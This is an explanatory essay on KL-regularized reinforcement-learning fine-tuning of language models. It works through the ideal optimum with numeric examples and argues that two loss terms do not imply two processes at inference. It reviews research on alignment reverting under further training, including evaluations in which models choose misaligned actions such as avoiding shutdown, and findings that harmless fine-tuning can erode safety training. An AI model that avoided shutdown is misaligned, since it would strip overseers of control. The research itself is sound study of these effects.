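# Two Terms in a Fine-Tuning Objective and Two Processes at Inference

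## The KL-regularized objective and the deployed network

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is a method of fine-tuning language models, which means training them further after pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. It uses a formula with two terms: a reward, which scores the model's answers and which training raises, and a penalty, which grows as the model departs from the version that fine-tuning started with. The method is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a second network that has learned to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Because the formula has two terms, people often describe the finished model as pulled between its pretraining and reward. Whether the formula supports that description depends on what the terms are and what remains of them after training.

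### From text to probabilities

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes how the model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.4, the answer has probability 0.2. A network that predicts one token at a time therefore also defines a distribution over complete answers to a prompt. *Definitions*, the glossary of Lambert's textbook the RLHF Book, uses the reinforcement-learning term "policy" and the symbol π for this distribution, which is what the fine-tuning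 formula is about.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to next-token scores. The tokens go in as numbers, many layers of arithmetic transform them using the network's weights, and a last layer turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to one. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes, all with the same weights.

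### Reward, reference model and KL divergence

The reward r is a single number assigned to a complete answer. In RLHF it comes from a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single score. For mathematics and programming, r often comes from a checker that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes that the objective has the same form in both cases and that only the source of r differs.

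When training maximizes reward alone, the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the single best-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Reward models capture them imperfectly, and a network can learn to exploit their errors. In *Regularization*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert lists what models produce when such optimization goes wrong: repeated text, switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in an absurd answer.

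The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π0, and to charge for departures from it. In most cases the starting model has already had some training on example conversations, so π0 is rarely the raw product of pretraining. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and the logarithm is natural. One can estimate the sum by drawing many answers from the model in training, subtracting each answer's log probability under the reference model from its log probability under the model in training, and averaging the differences. The sum is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the model in training gives substantial probability to answers that are very rare under the reference model.

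KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a true distance, although practitioners often speak of it as one. Suppose the reference model π0 gives some answer probability 0.1 and π gives it probability 1. Then KL(π‖π0) is log 10, about 2.30, but KL(π0‖π) is infinite because π gives zero probability to answers that π0 still produces.

With these pieces the KL-regularized objective for one prompt is

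J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π. Training raises the average of J over many prompts. The coefficient β sets how heavily the KL penalty counts against the reward, or, as Korbak and colleagues put it, how much reward it takes to justify departing from π0 by a certain distance. At β = 1, an additional unit of KL is worth its price only if it brings more than one additional unit of reward.

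The numerical value of β means little by itself. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates the β needed to reach a given pass rate when a checker gives 0 or 1. For a target distribution in which 90% of answers pass, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. In the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) adjusted β during training. They chose a target for the KL and used a controller that raised β when the model had drifted too far and lowered it when the model had drifted too little (Lambert, *Lecture 10*). Most developers who use the penalty now choose a small fixed value.

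Lambert describes the KL penalty as standard in most RLHF as of 2026, but sees it disappearing from recipes that train models to use tools over many steps. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent work, gives an agent-training objective with rewards but no KL term. According to Lambert, the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference model either. In TMax, a recipe for terminal agents on which Lambert worked, a small KL penalty made collapses during training less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set β to zero. An argument that starts from two terms in the objective does not apply to such a stage of training, because the KL term is absent.

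### The ideal optimum, with three answers

If π could be any distribution whatever, the objective would have an exact solution. Fan derives it by treating the probability of each answer as a free variable, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer y,

r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π0(y) ) + 1 ) − λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for all answers, log( π(y) / π0(y) ) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides gives the ideal optimum:

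π*(y) = π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,  with Z = Σ π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave in π, so π* is its only maximum. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It consists of the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with reward and then rescaled.

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities π0 = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), their rewards are r = (0, 1, 2), and β = 1, so less likely answers have higher rewards. The factors exp(r) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 0.544 and 0.739. Dividing these by their sum, Z ≈ 1.983, gives π* ≈ (0.353, 0.274, 0.373).

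The expected reward under π* is 0.274 × 1 + 0.373 × 2, or about 1.020, against 0.4 under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π*/π0) weighted by π*. The three logarithms are −0.684, 0.316 and 1.316, so the divergence is about 0.335. The objective is therefore 1.020 − 0.335, or about 0.684 when computed without rounding. This agrees with a general result in Dymetman's paper that the maximum value of the objective is β · log Z. Staying at the reference model would give 0.4. Answering C every time would give the full reward of 2 but a KL divergence of 2.303, for a total of −0.303, which is worse than not training.

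With the same reference model and rewards, other values of β give other optima:

| Setting | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0 |
| π*, β = 2 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 0.671 | 0.072 |
| π*, β = 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.020 | 0.335 |
| π*, β = 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.623 | 1.213 |
| Reward only, β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.000 | 2.303 |

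B's probability rises from 0.200 to 0.274 as β falls to 1, then drops as β falls further, although B's reward never changes. Each additional unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by exp(1/β), so as β falls, B gains on A, but C gains on both.

### What training actually reaches

Nobody computes π* for a real language model, because Z is a sum over all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 answers of 100 tokens. Training instead repeatedly samples a few answers, scores them and adjusts the weights slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the classic algorithm for this, "one approximate optimizer" for the objective. Fan adds that in practice PPO and its relatives optimize approximations of J.

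Korbak and colleagues warn that π*, the ideal optimum, may lie outside the set of distributions that a given network can represent. Dymetman distinguishes this misspecification gap from an optimization gap, in which training fails to find the best available weights, and illustrates the misspecification gap with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates one of 27 possible sequences, each three tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of three, and a checker accepts those whose last token matches the first. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Yet the reference model, restricted to the nine accepted sequences, gives about 49% to the six that do not repeat one token throughout. Dymetman also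 reports collapse at small β in a version of the model that could represent the target exactly, so better capacity alone did not prevent it.

A toy example with 27 outputs cannot show how far a large network ends up from its ideal optimum, and Dymetman offers the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, without a guarantee. The toy example does show that π* is a property of the objective, whereas the trained network's distribution depends on the architecture and the course of training. In the three-answer example, the training targets are 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, and a real network would end up near them or, in bad cases, far away.

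### What is in memory, during training and after

*Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts at least four models in ordinary PPO training: the model being trained, a frozen reference model, a frozen reward model, and a critic, which estimates how much reward an answer will earn to make the updates less noisy. In *HybridFlow*, a paper on software for such training, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide each round into three stages. First, the model being trained writes answers to a batch of prompts. Next, the other three models each process the prompts and answers in a single forward pass. The reference model returns log-probabilities, the reward model returns rewards, and the critic returns its estimates. Last, an optimizer updates the weights of the model being trained and the critic. The reward is usually a single number given at the end of an answer, while the KL penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement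 Learning* (2026) explains, is applied to every token as a difference of log-probabilities.

Even during training, only the model being trained generates text. The reference model and the reward model score the answers it has produced.

The memory requirements differ accordingly. Sheng and colleagues note that the hardware has to hold only the weights for the reference and reward models. For the two networks that learn, it must also hold gradients (the computed direction of change for each weight) and the optimizer's running records. Nearly all of this is unnecessary in deployment. Systems that serve a language model to users have to hold its weights and a cache of intermediate results for the tokens already processed, so the network doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

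| Component | During training | In ordinary deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the trained model | Present, changing | Present, fixed |
| Cache for tokens already processed | Present while it writes | Present while it writes |
| Reference model π0 | Present, frozen | Absent |
| Reward model or checker | Present | Absent |
| Critic | Present in PPO | Absent |
| Gradients and optimizer records | Present | Absent |
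| β | A setting in the training code | Absent |

The training column varies with the recipe. A checker can replace the reward model, and some algorithms replace the critic by comparing several answers to the same prompt. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures the KL penalty against the slightly older copy of the model that wrote the training answers, which removes the need for a separate reference model. The deployment column varies less. A company can run a second model alongside the first when it serves users, but the objective doesn't require this. Ordinarily, one set of weights repeatedly turns text into logits, and nothing outside the network computes a reward or a KL divergence.

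That inventory doesn't settle what happens inside the single set of weights. Training could in principle have built into them one process that plays the role of the reference model and another that plays the role of the reward. Does a two-term objective give any reason to think that the deployed network runs two processes?

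## The inference from two loss terms to two pulls, step by step

An argument from a two-term objective to two processes has to pass through several claims. Written out in full, there are six:

1. The objective is a sum of two terms, a reward and a KL penalty.
2. Each update to the weights is a sum of two contributions, one from each term.
3. The logarithm of the ideal optimum is a sum: log π* = log π0 + r/β − log Z.
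4. The trained network's logits equal the reference model's logits plus a difference.
5. The trained network computes two quantities and combines them.
6. Each of those quantities is a drive.

Each line in the list is about a different subject, so support for one line does not carry over to the next. The list can read like a derivation because every line mentions a pair of things.

| Claim | What it is about | Kind of claim | What would support it |
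|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms in the objective | Training code | Definition | Reading the code |
| Two contributions to an update | Changes in the weights | Calculus | Differentiating the objective |
| Log of the ideal optimum is a sum | An ideal distribution | Algebra | The derivation of π* |
| Logits are reference plus difference | Outputs of two networks | Arithmetic identity | Subtraction |
| Two quantities, computed and combined | The forward pass | Empirical | Finding both inside the network and changing one alone |
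| Each quantity is a drive | How to describe the system | Philosophical | An account of drives, and evidence that the quantities fit it |

The objective in ordinary RLHF has two terms, while recipes that set β to zero have only one. With two terms, the gradient of the sum is the sum of the gradients, so each update has two contributions. Many optimizers also divide the gradient by a running measure of its size, so how far the reward moves a weight depends partly on the penalty. Suppose the reward's contribution raises a weight by 0.03 and the penalty's contribution lowers it by 0.01. A weight of 0.50 becomes 0.52, and the finished model's file contains 0.52 with no record of the two amounts.

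The sum in the third claim is exact for the ideal optimum, π*, which the trained network only approximates. For answer C in the three-answer example, log 0.1 + 2 − log Z is about −0.987, which gives the probability 0.373. Even if the network matched π* perfectly, that would not determine how it computes the probabilities. A lookup table that holds 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373 reproduces π* exactly without containing π0 or r.

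The formula covers complete answers, but a language model chooses one token at a time. For each token, the ideal optimum multiplies the reference model's probability by an average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might continue from there, and then rescales. A network that produced π* by adding two numbers at each step would therefore need its second number to be a forecast about possible continuations rather than the reward itself.

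### A logit difference exists for any two networks

The fourth claim is about actual logits, so it seems to apply the argument to the real network. Suppose that only three tokens matter at some point in an answer. The fine-tuned model gives them logits of 3, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them 1, 2 and 0, so the differences are 2, −1 and 0. The reference logits might seem to be the contribution of pretraining, and the differences the contribution of reward.

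An unrelated network with the same vocabulary, which other people trained on different data, might give the same tokens logits of 0, 0 and 4.

| Token | Fine-tuned | Reference | Fine-tuned minus reference | Unrelated | Fine-tuned minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Lyon | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The fine-tuned logits equal the unrelated network's logits plus 3, 1 and −4. This decomposition is as exact as the one with the reference model, but that is no reason to think the fine-tuned model runs the unrelated network internally and then corrects its output. The reference logits also equal the fine-tuned logits plus −2, 1 and 0. If such an identity showed that a network contains both parts, the reference model would have contained the fine-tuned model before fine-tuning.

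Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, make the generality explicit. They call the difference in log-probabilities between a fine-tuned model and its base model the "behavior delta", and they point out that any language model can count as the ideal optimum of some KL-regularized objective. One only has to define the reward as

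r(y) = β · log( π_ft(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π_ft is the fine-tuned model and π_ref the base model. With this reward, exp(r/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and multiplying it by π_ref gives back π_ft.

The same construction works with the unrelated network as the reference. If β = 1 and each of the three tokens counts as a complete answer, rewards of 3, 1 and −4 make the fine-tuned model the exact optimum of an objective it was never trained on. At β = 2, rewards of 6, 2 and −8 do the same. One therefore cannot tell from the outputs alone which reference model, reward or β the training used, or whether it included a KL penalty.

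Mitchell and colleagues describe their split as a "clear delineation of the loci of information gained from pre-training and fine-tuning". The split is reasonable as bookkeeping, because the base log-probabilities come from a model that was never fine-tuned and the delta records what changed. It is also useful in practice, because they can run three networks together and add the delta from a pair of small models to the output of a larger base model. But "loci" suggests places, and the subtraction does not locate anything inside the fine-tuned network.

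The fifth claim depends on a fact about the forward pass. One program could store the list (3, 1, 0) and print it, while another could store (1, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 0), add them and print the same result. If a programmer replaces the second list with zeros, the adding program prints the reference logits, but the other program has no second list to replace. Each list in the adding program is a run-time process in a minimal sense, because it is a part of the computation that supplies its own intermediate quantity and that someone can change without changing the rest. A fine-tuned network could resemble either program, or something in between, and we can find out which only by studying its internals.

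Even then, the sixth claim would not follow. A cash register calculates the price of the goods and the tax separately and adds them, but nobody says it has a drive towards tax. Whether a quantity inside a language model counts as a drive depends on what a drive is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What people mean by a pull

The inference is appealing partly because people use the word "pull" for at least four different things. Lambert writes that a rising β "pulls the policy back" during training. This training pull is the contribution of one term of the objective to a weight update, and it stops when training stops. "Pull" can also mean a tendency to revert, where further training on other data moves the finished model's behaviour back towards the base model's. It can mean a statistical resemblance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the base model's. Finally, it can mean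 a component that is active at inference, which is the sense the fifth claim requires.

The fine-tuned model's resemblance to the base model is the easiest of these to establish, but it is the weakest evidence of a process. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually runs for much less time than pretraining did, so much of the old behaviour should survive even if nothing actively maintains it.

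In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much of pretraining's effect survives further training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the texts about AI, and then gave every model the same further training. Each test question offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. For one model, synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of the pretraining data. After the further training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, that model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on ordinary data.

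So differences from pretraining can last, but they did not last in the way we would expect from a steady pull towards the starting point. A third model, whose data included extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, began with 51% misaligned choices, compared with 45% for the model with ordinary data. After identical further training, it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

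### Elasticity: reversion under further training

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the tendency to revert "elasticity". Alignment here means training a model towards a desired behaviour, such as giving safe answers. They define an aligned model as elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than the alignment did, brings it back to within a fixed distance of the model before alignment.

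Ji and colleagues base their theoretical argument on compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly: a token it gives probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token it gives probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training loss therefore shortens the encoded text. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, assume that a model of limited size captures only the top layers, and weight each dataset in the combined tree by its size. The pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, with k very large. They then consider adding a small third dataset, and prove that as it grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to k. If k is 1,000, compression of the alignment data worsens on the order of a thousand times faster.

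The proof assumes that the probabilities in all the trees follow the same Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. I would add only that the model in the theorem fits all three datasets together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning presents the new data alone, after the rest, and that this difference matters here.

Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end. When someone stretches the pair, the same force runs through both springs, and the stiffer one lengthens less. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model's distribution and a dataset's distribution plays the part of lengthening:

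F ∝ |D| · ΔKL

F, the product of a dataset's size and the change in its divergence, is the same for both datasets. If the pretraining set has size 1,000 and its divergence changes by 0.001, then the divergence of an alignment set of size 1 changes by 1, and F is 1 in each case.

The first set of experiments tests resistance by comparing how hard it is to train a model in two directions. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) and BeaverTails (safe and unsafe answers). They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and collected every checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts. In forward alignment, they trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers, and in inverse alignment they did the reverse.

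Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gaps varied a lot. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, going from the third checkpoint back to the first gave a loss of 0.167, against 0.235 in the forward direction. For the same model on TruthfulQA, the losses between the second and third checkpoints were nearly equal, at 0.1719 for inverse alignment and 0.1721 for forward.

A lower loss does not by itself show a pull toward the pretrained distribution. The two directions use different target texts, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict. None of these runs returned a model to its pretrained state either, since even the earliest checkpoint had been trained on a third of the fine-tuning data.

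**Rebound.** In the other experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers) and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster once negative training began, then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The pattern persisted when negative training came first and, in the film-review task, when the second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

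Resistance is a difference between training losses, and rebound is the speed at which a score changes under further training. Both require running an optimizer, so a deployed model that answers prompts with fixed weights has neither.

The alignment stage in these experiments was also plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Its loss has one term, with no reward and no KL penalty against a reference model, so the reversion that Ji and colleagues found cannot be a remnant of such a penalty.

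### Two forces from a loss with one term

Later work on the same effect shows that the number of "forces" need not match the number of terms in a loss. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also study supervised fine-tuning. The gradient of its loss with respect to the logits is the model's current probabilities minus the target probabilities. They work out how each part of this difference changes an alignment score, which is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. The target probabilities produce what they call the driving force, and the current probabilities produce the rebound force. The two forces come from how they group the parts of a single loss term's gradient.

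In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force is

−s · Σ a² + (1 − s) · Σ b²

Here s is the probability of an acceptable answer, and a and b are the probabilities of individual tokens within acceptable and unacceptable answers. A model with s = 0.9 whose unacceptable answers have ten equally likely first tokens has Σ b² = 0.1. If its acceptable answers all start with the same token, Σ a² is 1 and the force is −0.89. If its acceptable answers also have ten equally likely first tokens, Σ a² is 0.1 and the force is −0.08. The rebound force is about eleven times as strong in the narrower model. The formula contains only the current model's probabilities, not the pretraining distribution.

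Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness by training models to refuse harmful requests, with refusals ranging from one fixed sentence to ten different styles. They then trained the models on general instructions unrelated to safety. This tests reversion better than training on unsafe answers, which would lower the safety score whether or not the models were reverting. Models with narrower refusals started at the same safety level but lost safety faster. Misaligned models also quickly lost their misalignment when trained on benign data. Huang and colleagues present these results as evidence consistent with their framework, because nobody can measure the forces directly in a large model.

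One of their measurements is evidence that reversing safety training does not simply return a model to its pretrained state. They took versions of Gemma-2-2B that had gone through safety training and then reversal, and whose safety scores were back at the baseline. In one run, the base model's average log-probability per token on the original safety data was −1.376, compared with −1.152 for a reversed model that had received 128 steps of safety training and −1.041 for one that had received 1,024. The reversed models' output distributions therefore still differed from the base model's, even though their safety scores had returned to baseline. Models with longer safety training also relearned the safe behaviour faster.

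Fast reversion to pretrained behaviour does not establish that pretraining exerts a pull at run time. It suggests that the old behaviour is still stored somewhere in the weights, but a network can retain what it needs to relearn a behaviour quickly without using it to produce the current answer. If fast reversion did reveal a pull towards pretraining, fast relearning would also reveal a pull towards the safety data, and each further stage of training could add another. The number of pulls would then depend on the model's training history and need not be two.

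### From further training to "model behavior"

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, restate the elasticity result more strongly. They cite the spring formula, note that pretraining datasets are vastly larger than alignment datasets, and conclude that the pretrained distribution exerts "orders of magnitude stronger 'pull' on model behavior".

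Under the formula, the force in the spring analogy is equal for both datasets, but the changes in their divergences differ by orders of magnitude. Pretraining would exert the greater force only if both divergences changed by the same amount, which the theorem rules out. The wording has also shifted from what happens to a model under further training to "model behavior", which includes the behavior of deployed models.

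Bach and colleagues' own experiments all concern further training. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen from a larger set by the size of the gradient each produced. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen-2.5-7B had a KL divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the aligned one. With moderate gradients, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 18.4% in the large-gradient run, but only to 5.8% in the moderate-gradient run. They also checked whether large gradients point from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. They found a modest tendency in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this analysis preliminary.

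Tice and colleagues go further in their introduction, where they cite Ji and colleagues for the finding that language models "mechanistically resist further training". The possible mechanism Ji and colleagues discuss is the compression account. They measured losses and scores, and did not examine the computation inside any network.

This language still has a good defence. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it is made in such a way that it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a model with fixed weights can already have a tendency to revert that shows only when someone trains it. "Pull towards pretraining" is a short name for that tendency, and it helps us predict that a little harmless fine-tuning may weaken safety and that more alignment data of the same narrow kind may not help much. Bach and colleagues started from the idea of an elastic pull and developed a practical method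 that preserved more of the models' safety by leaving out the examples with the largest gradients.

The defence works as long as the predictions are about further training. Just as a glass can be fragile without continuously breaking inside, a model can be elastic without a process that draws each answer towards the base model. A deployed assistant may still slide back towards its pretraining over a long conversation, but showing this would require evidence from conversations with the weights held fixed.

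## Rewriting the same objective with a different number of terms

Huang and colleagues found two "forces" in a loss with a single term. People usually write the KL-regularized objective with two terms, but a few lines of algebra turn it into one term, or into two different ones, without changing its value for any model. If we inferred the number of processes a trained network runs from the number of terms, our answer would depend on how we wrote the objective.

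The rewritings all use the KL divergence as an average over answers drawn from π: KL(π‖π0) = E[log π − log π0].

### Folding the penalty into the reward

Because the reward and the penalty are both averages over the same answers, they combine into one:

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)
= E[r] − β · E[log π − log π0]
= E[r + β · (log π0 − log π)]
= E[r′]

The new reward r′ is higher for answers that are likely under the reference model and lower for answers that are already likely under the model in training. The objective now looks like plain reward maximization, but r′ depends on the weights of the model in training and so changes as they change. Korbak (2024) therefore argues, in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that this is not a standard reinforcement-learning objective.

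In the three-answer example with β = 1, the model starts as the reference model, so log π0 − log π is zero and r′ equals the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At the ideal optimum, r′ is about 0.684 for all three answers. If the model went on to answer C every time, r′ for C would fall to −0.303, whereas an ordinary reward for C would stay at 2.

A reward that depends on the weights normally adds a second term to the gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that here the extra term is zero on average. Its average is proportional to the gradient of the sum of all the model's probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. A training program can therefore compute r′, treat it as a fixed number for one update, and apply an ordinary policy-gradient method. Some implementations do this,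 while others keep the penalty as a separate loss.

### One divergence from one target

The definition of the ideal optimum, log π* = log π0 + r/β − log Z, can be solved for the reward:

r = β · (log π* − log π0 + log Z)

Substituting this into the objective makes the reference model cancel:

J(π) = E[r − β · log π + β · log π0]
= E[β · log π* − β · log π0 + β · log Z − β · log π + β · log π0]
= −β · E[log π − log π*] + β · log Z
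= −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z

β · log Z does not depend on π, so raising J means reducing the divergence from a single target, π*. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states as a lemma that β times this divergence equals the gap between the model's objective value and the best achievable value. In the example, the reference model has a divergence of 0.284 from π*, so its objective value is 0.684 − 0.284 = 0.4. A model that always answers C has a divergence of 0.987, so its objective value is −0.303.

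The two terms still appear in the definition of π*, but they describe how to construct the target and are not parts of the target itself, as the lookup-table example showed.

The algebra also works in the other direction. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and training reduces its KL divergence from a teacher model on those answers. This objective has one term. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probability of a third model, π_ref, and obtain two. Minimizing KL(π‖π_teacher) is the same as maximizing

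E[log(π_teacher/π_ref)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

This is a reward minus a KL penalty with β = 1. The third model can be any model, because it cancels out. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) rewrites the objective in the same way with an arbitrary reference model and stresses that this is an exact reformulation, not an additional regularizer.

A student trained only to match its teacher can also be described as trained on a two-term objective, and the penalty term can involve a model that was never loaded during training.

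The same objective can also be written with more than two terms. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter student towards a target that combines the student's own base model with the difference between two 4-billion-parameter models, one with reinforcement learning and one without. The paper describes this target as a single "proxy teacher", as the solution of a reward-minus-KL objective, and as a product of three experts, one of them negated.

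### Exchanging the reference model for another distribution

The last rewriting keeps two terms but changes what they are. Let μ be any distribution that gives every answer some probability. Adding and subtracting log μ gives

J(π) = E[r] − β · E[log π − log π0]
= E[r] − β · E[log π − log μ + log μ − log π0]
= E[r + β · log(π0/μ)] − β · KL(π‖μ)

The penalty now measures departure from μ, and the reward has absorbed the difference between π0 and μ. If μ is uniform in the three-answer example, each answer has a reference probability of 1/3. The new rewards are

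A: 0 + log(0.7 × 3) ≈ 0.742
B: 1 + log(0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.489
C: 2 + log(0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.796

Multiplying 1/3 by the exponentials of these numbers gives 0.700, 0.544 and 0.739 again, so Z and the ideal optimum are unchanged. But the reason for A's 35% probability is different. Originally, A had zero reward and was likely only because the reference model gave it a high probability. Now the reference distribution is uniform, and A is likely because its reward is nearly as high as C's.

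Other choices of μ change the story further:

| Reference distribution (A, B, C) | Rewards (A, B, C) | Expected reward at π* | KL from the reference distribution at π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.020 | 0.335 |
| Uniform: 1/3 each | 0.742, 0.489, 0.796 | 0.693 | 0.008 |
| π0 reversed: 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 1.946, 1, 0.054 | 0.981 | 0.297 |
| π*: 0.353, 0.274, 0.373 | 0.684, 0.684, 0.684 | 0.684 | 0 |

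The objective is 0.684 in every row, apart from rounding. The penalty subtracts about a third of the expected reward when π0 is the reference, and about 1% when the uniform distribution is. The third row swaps the roles of A and C, so A has the highest reward and the reference distribution favours C. The last row is the single-target form, where the reward is constant.

Uniform references have a long history in reinforcement learning. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) notes that a KL penalty against a uniform distribution acts, up to a constant, as an entropy bonus, which is a reward for spreading probability over many options. Written this way, the objective becomes

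J(π) = E[r + β · log π0] + β · H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's distribution. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the RLHF objective in this form and put the label "KL penalty" under β · log π0 alone, inside the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues then move from complete answers to individual tokens. For each possible next token, the ideal optimum depends on a single number, Q, which is the sum of the token's reward, β times its log-probability under the reference model, and the value of what can follow. They show that one can read the logits of any language model as the optimal Q for some reward. On this reading, each logit is a single quantity that already includes the reference model's term. This is no better evidence for one process at inference than the usual two-term formula is for two processes, because both describe the same outputs.

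The reward and the penalty can both come from the same pretrained model. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a KL-regularized objective in which the reward is the base model's log-probability. In the three-answer example with β = 1, this reward would square the reference probabilities and rescale them to about 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019, producing a sharper version of the pretrained model.

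### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that the single-target form is the most revealing because it makes fine-tuning a case of Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for some evidence, and rescales the results to get a posterior distribution. Here the prior is the reference model π0, the evidence enters as exp(r/β), and the posterior is π*.

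The derivation assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) can be a probability, and introduces a yes-or-no variable for optimality. An answer with reward r has probability exp(r) of a "yes". Subtracting 2 from every reward in the three-answer example gives −2, −1 and 0, and leaves the ideal optimum unchanged. The probabilities of a "yes" are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.095, 0.074 and 0.100, which sum to 0.268. Dividing by that sum gives 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, as before.

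In this picture, the training objective J is a lower bound on the log-probability of a "yes", which is log 0.268 here, or about −1.316. The bound holds for any model π and is exact at π*. With the shifted rewards, J is −1.6 for the reference model. Raising such a bound to approximate a posterior is a standard technique called variational inference.

The evidence is artificial because nobody observes whether an answer is optimal. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a generalized Bayes update.

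Korbak, Perez and Buckley see two advantages in the Bayesian reading over ordinary reinforcement learning. It explains why the penalty belongs in the objective, where it could otherwise look like an ad hoc fix for collapse. It also separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a method for reaching it. One method is fine-tuning, and another is to sample from the unchanged original model and discard unacceptable answers.

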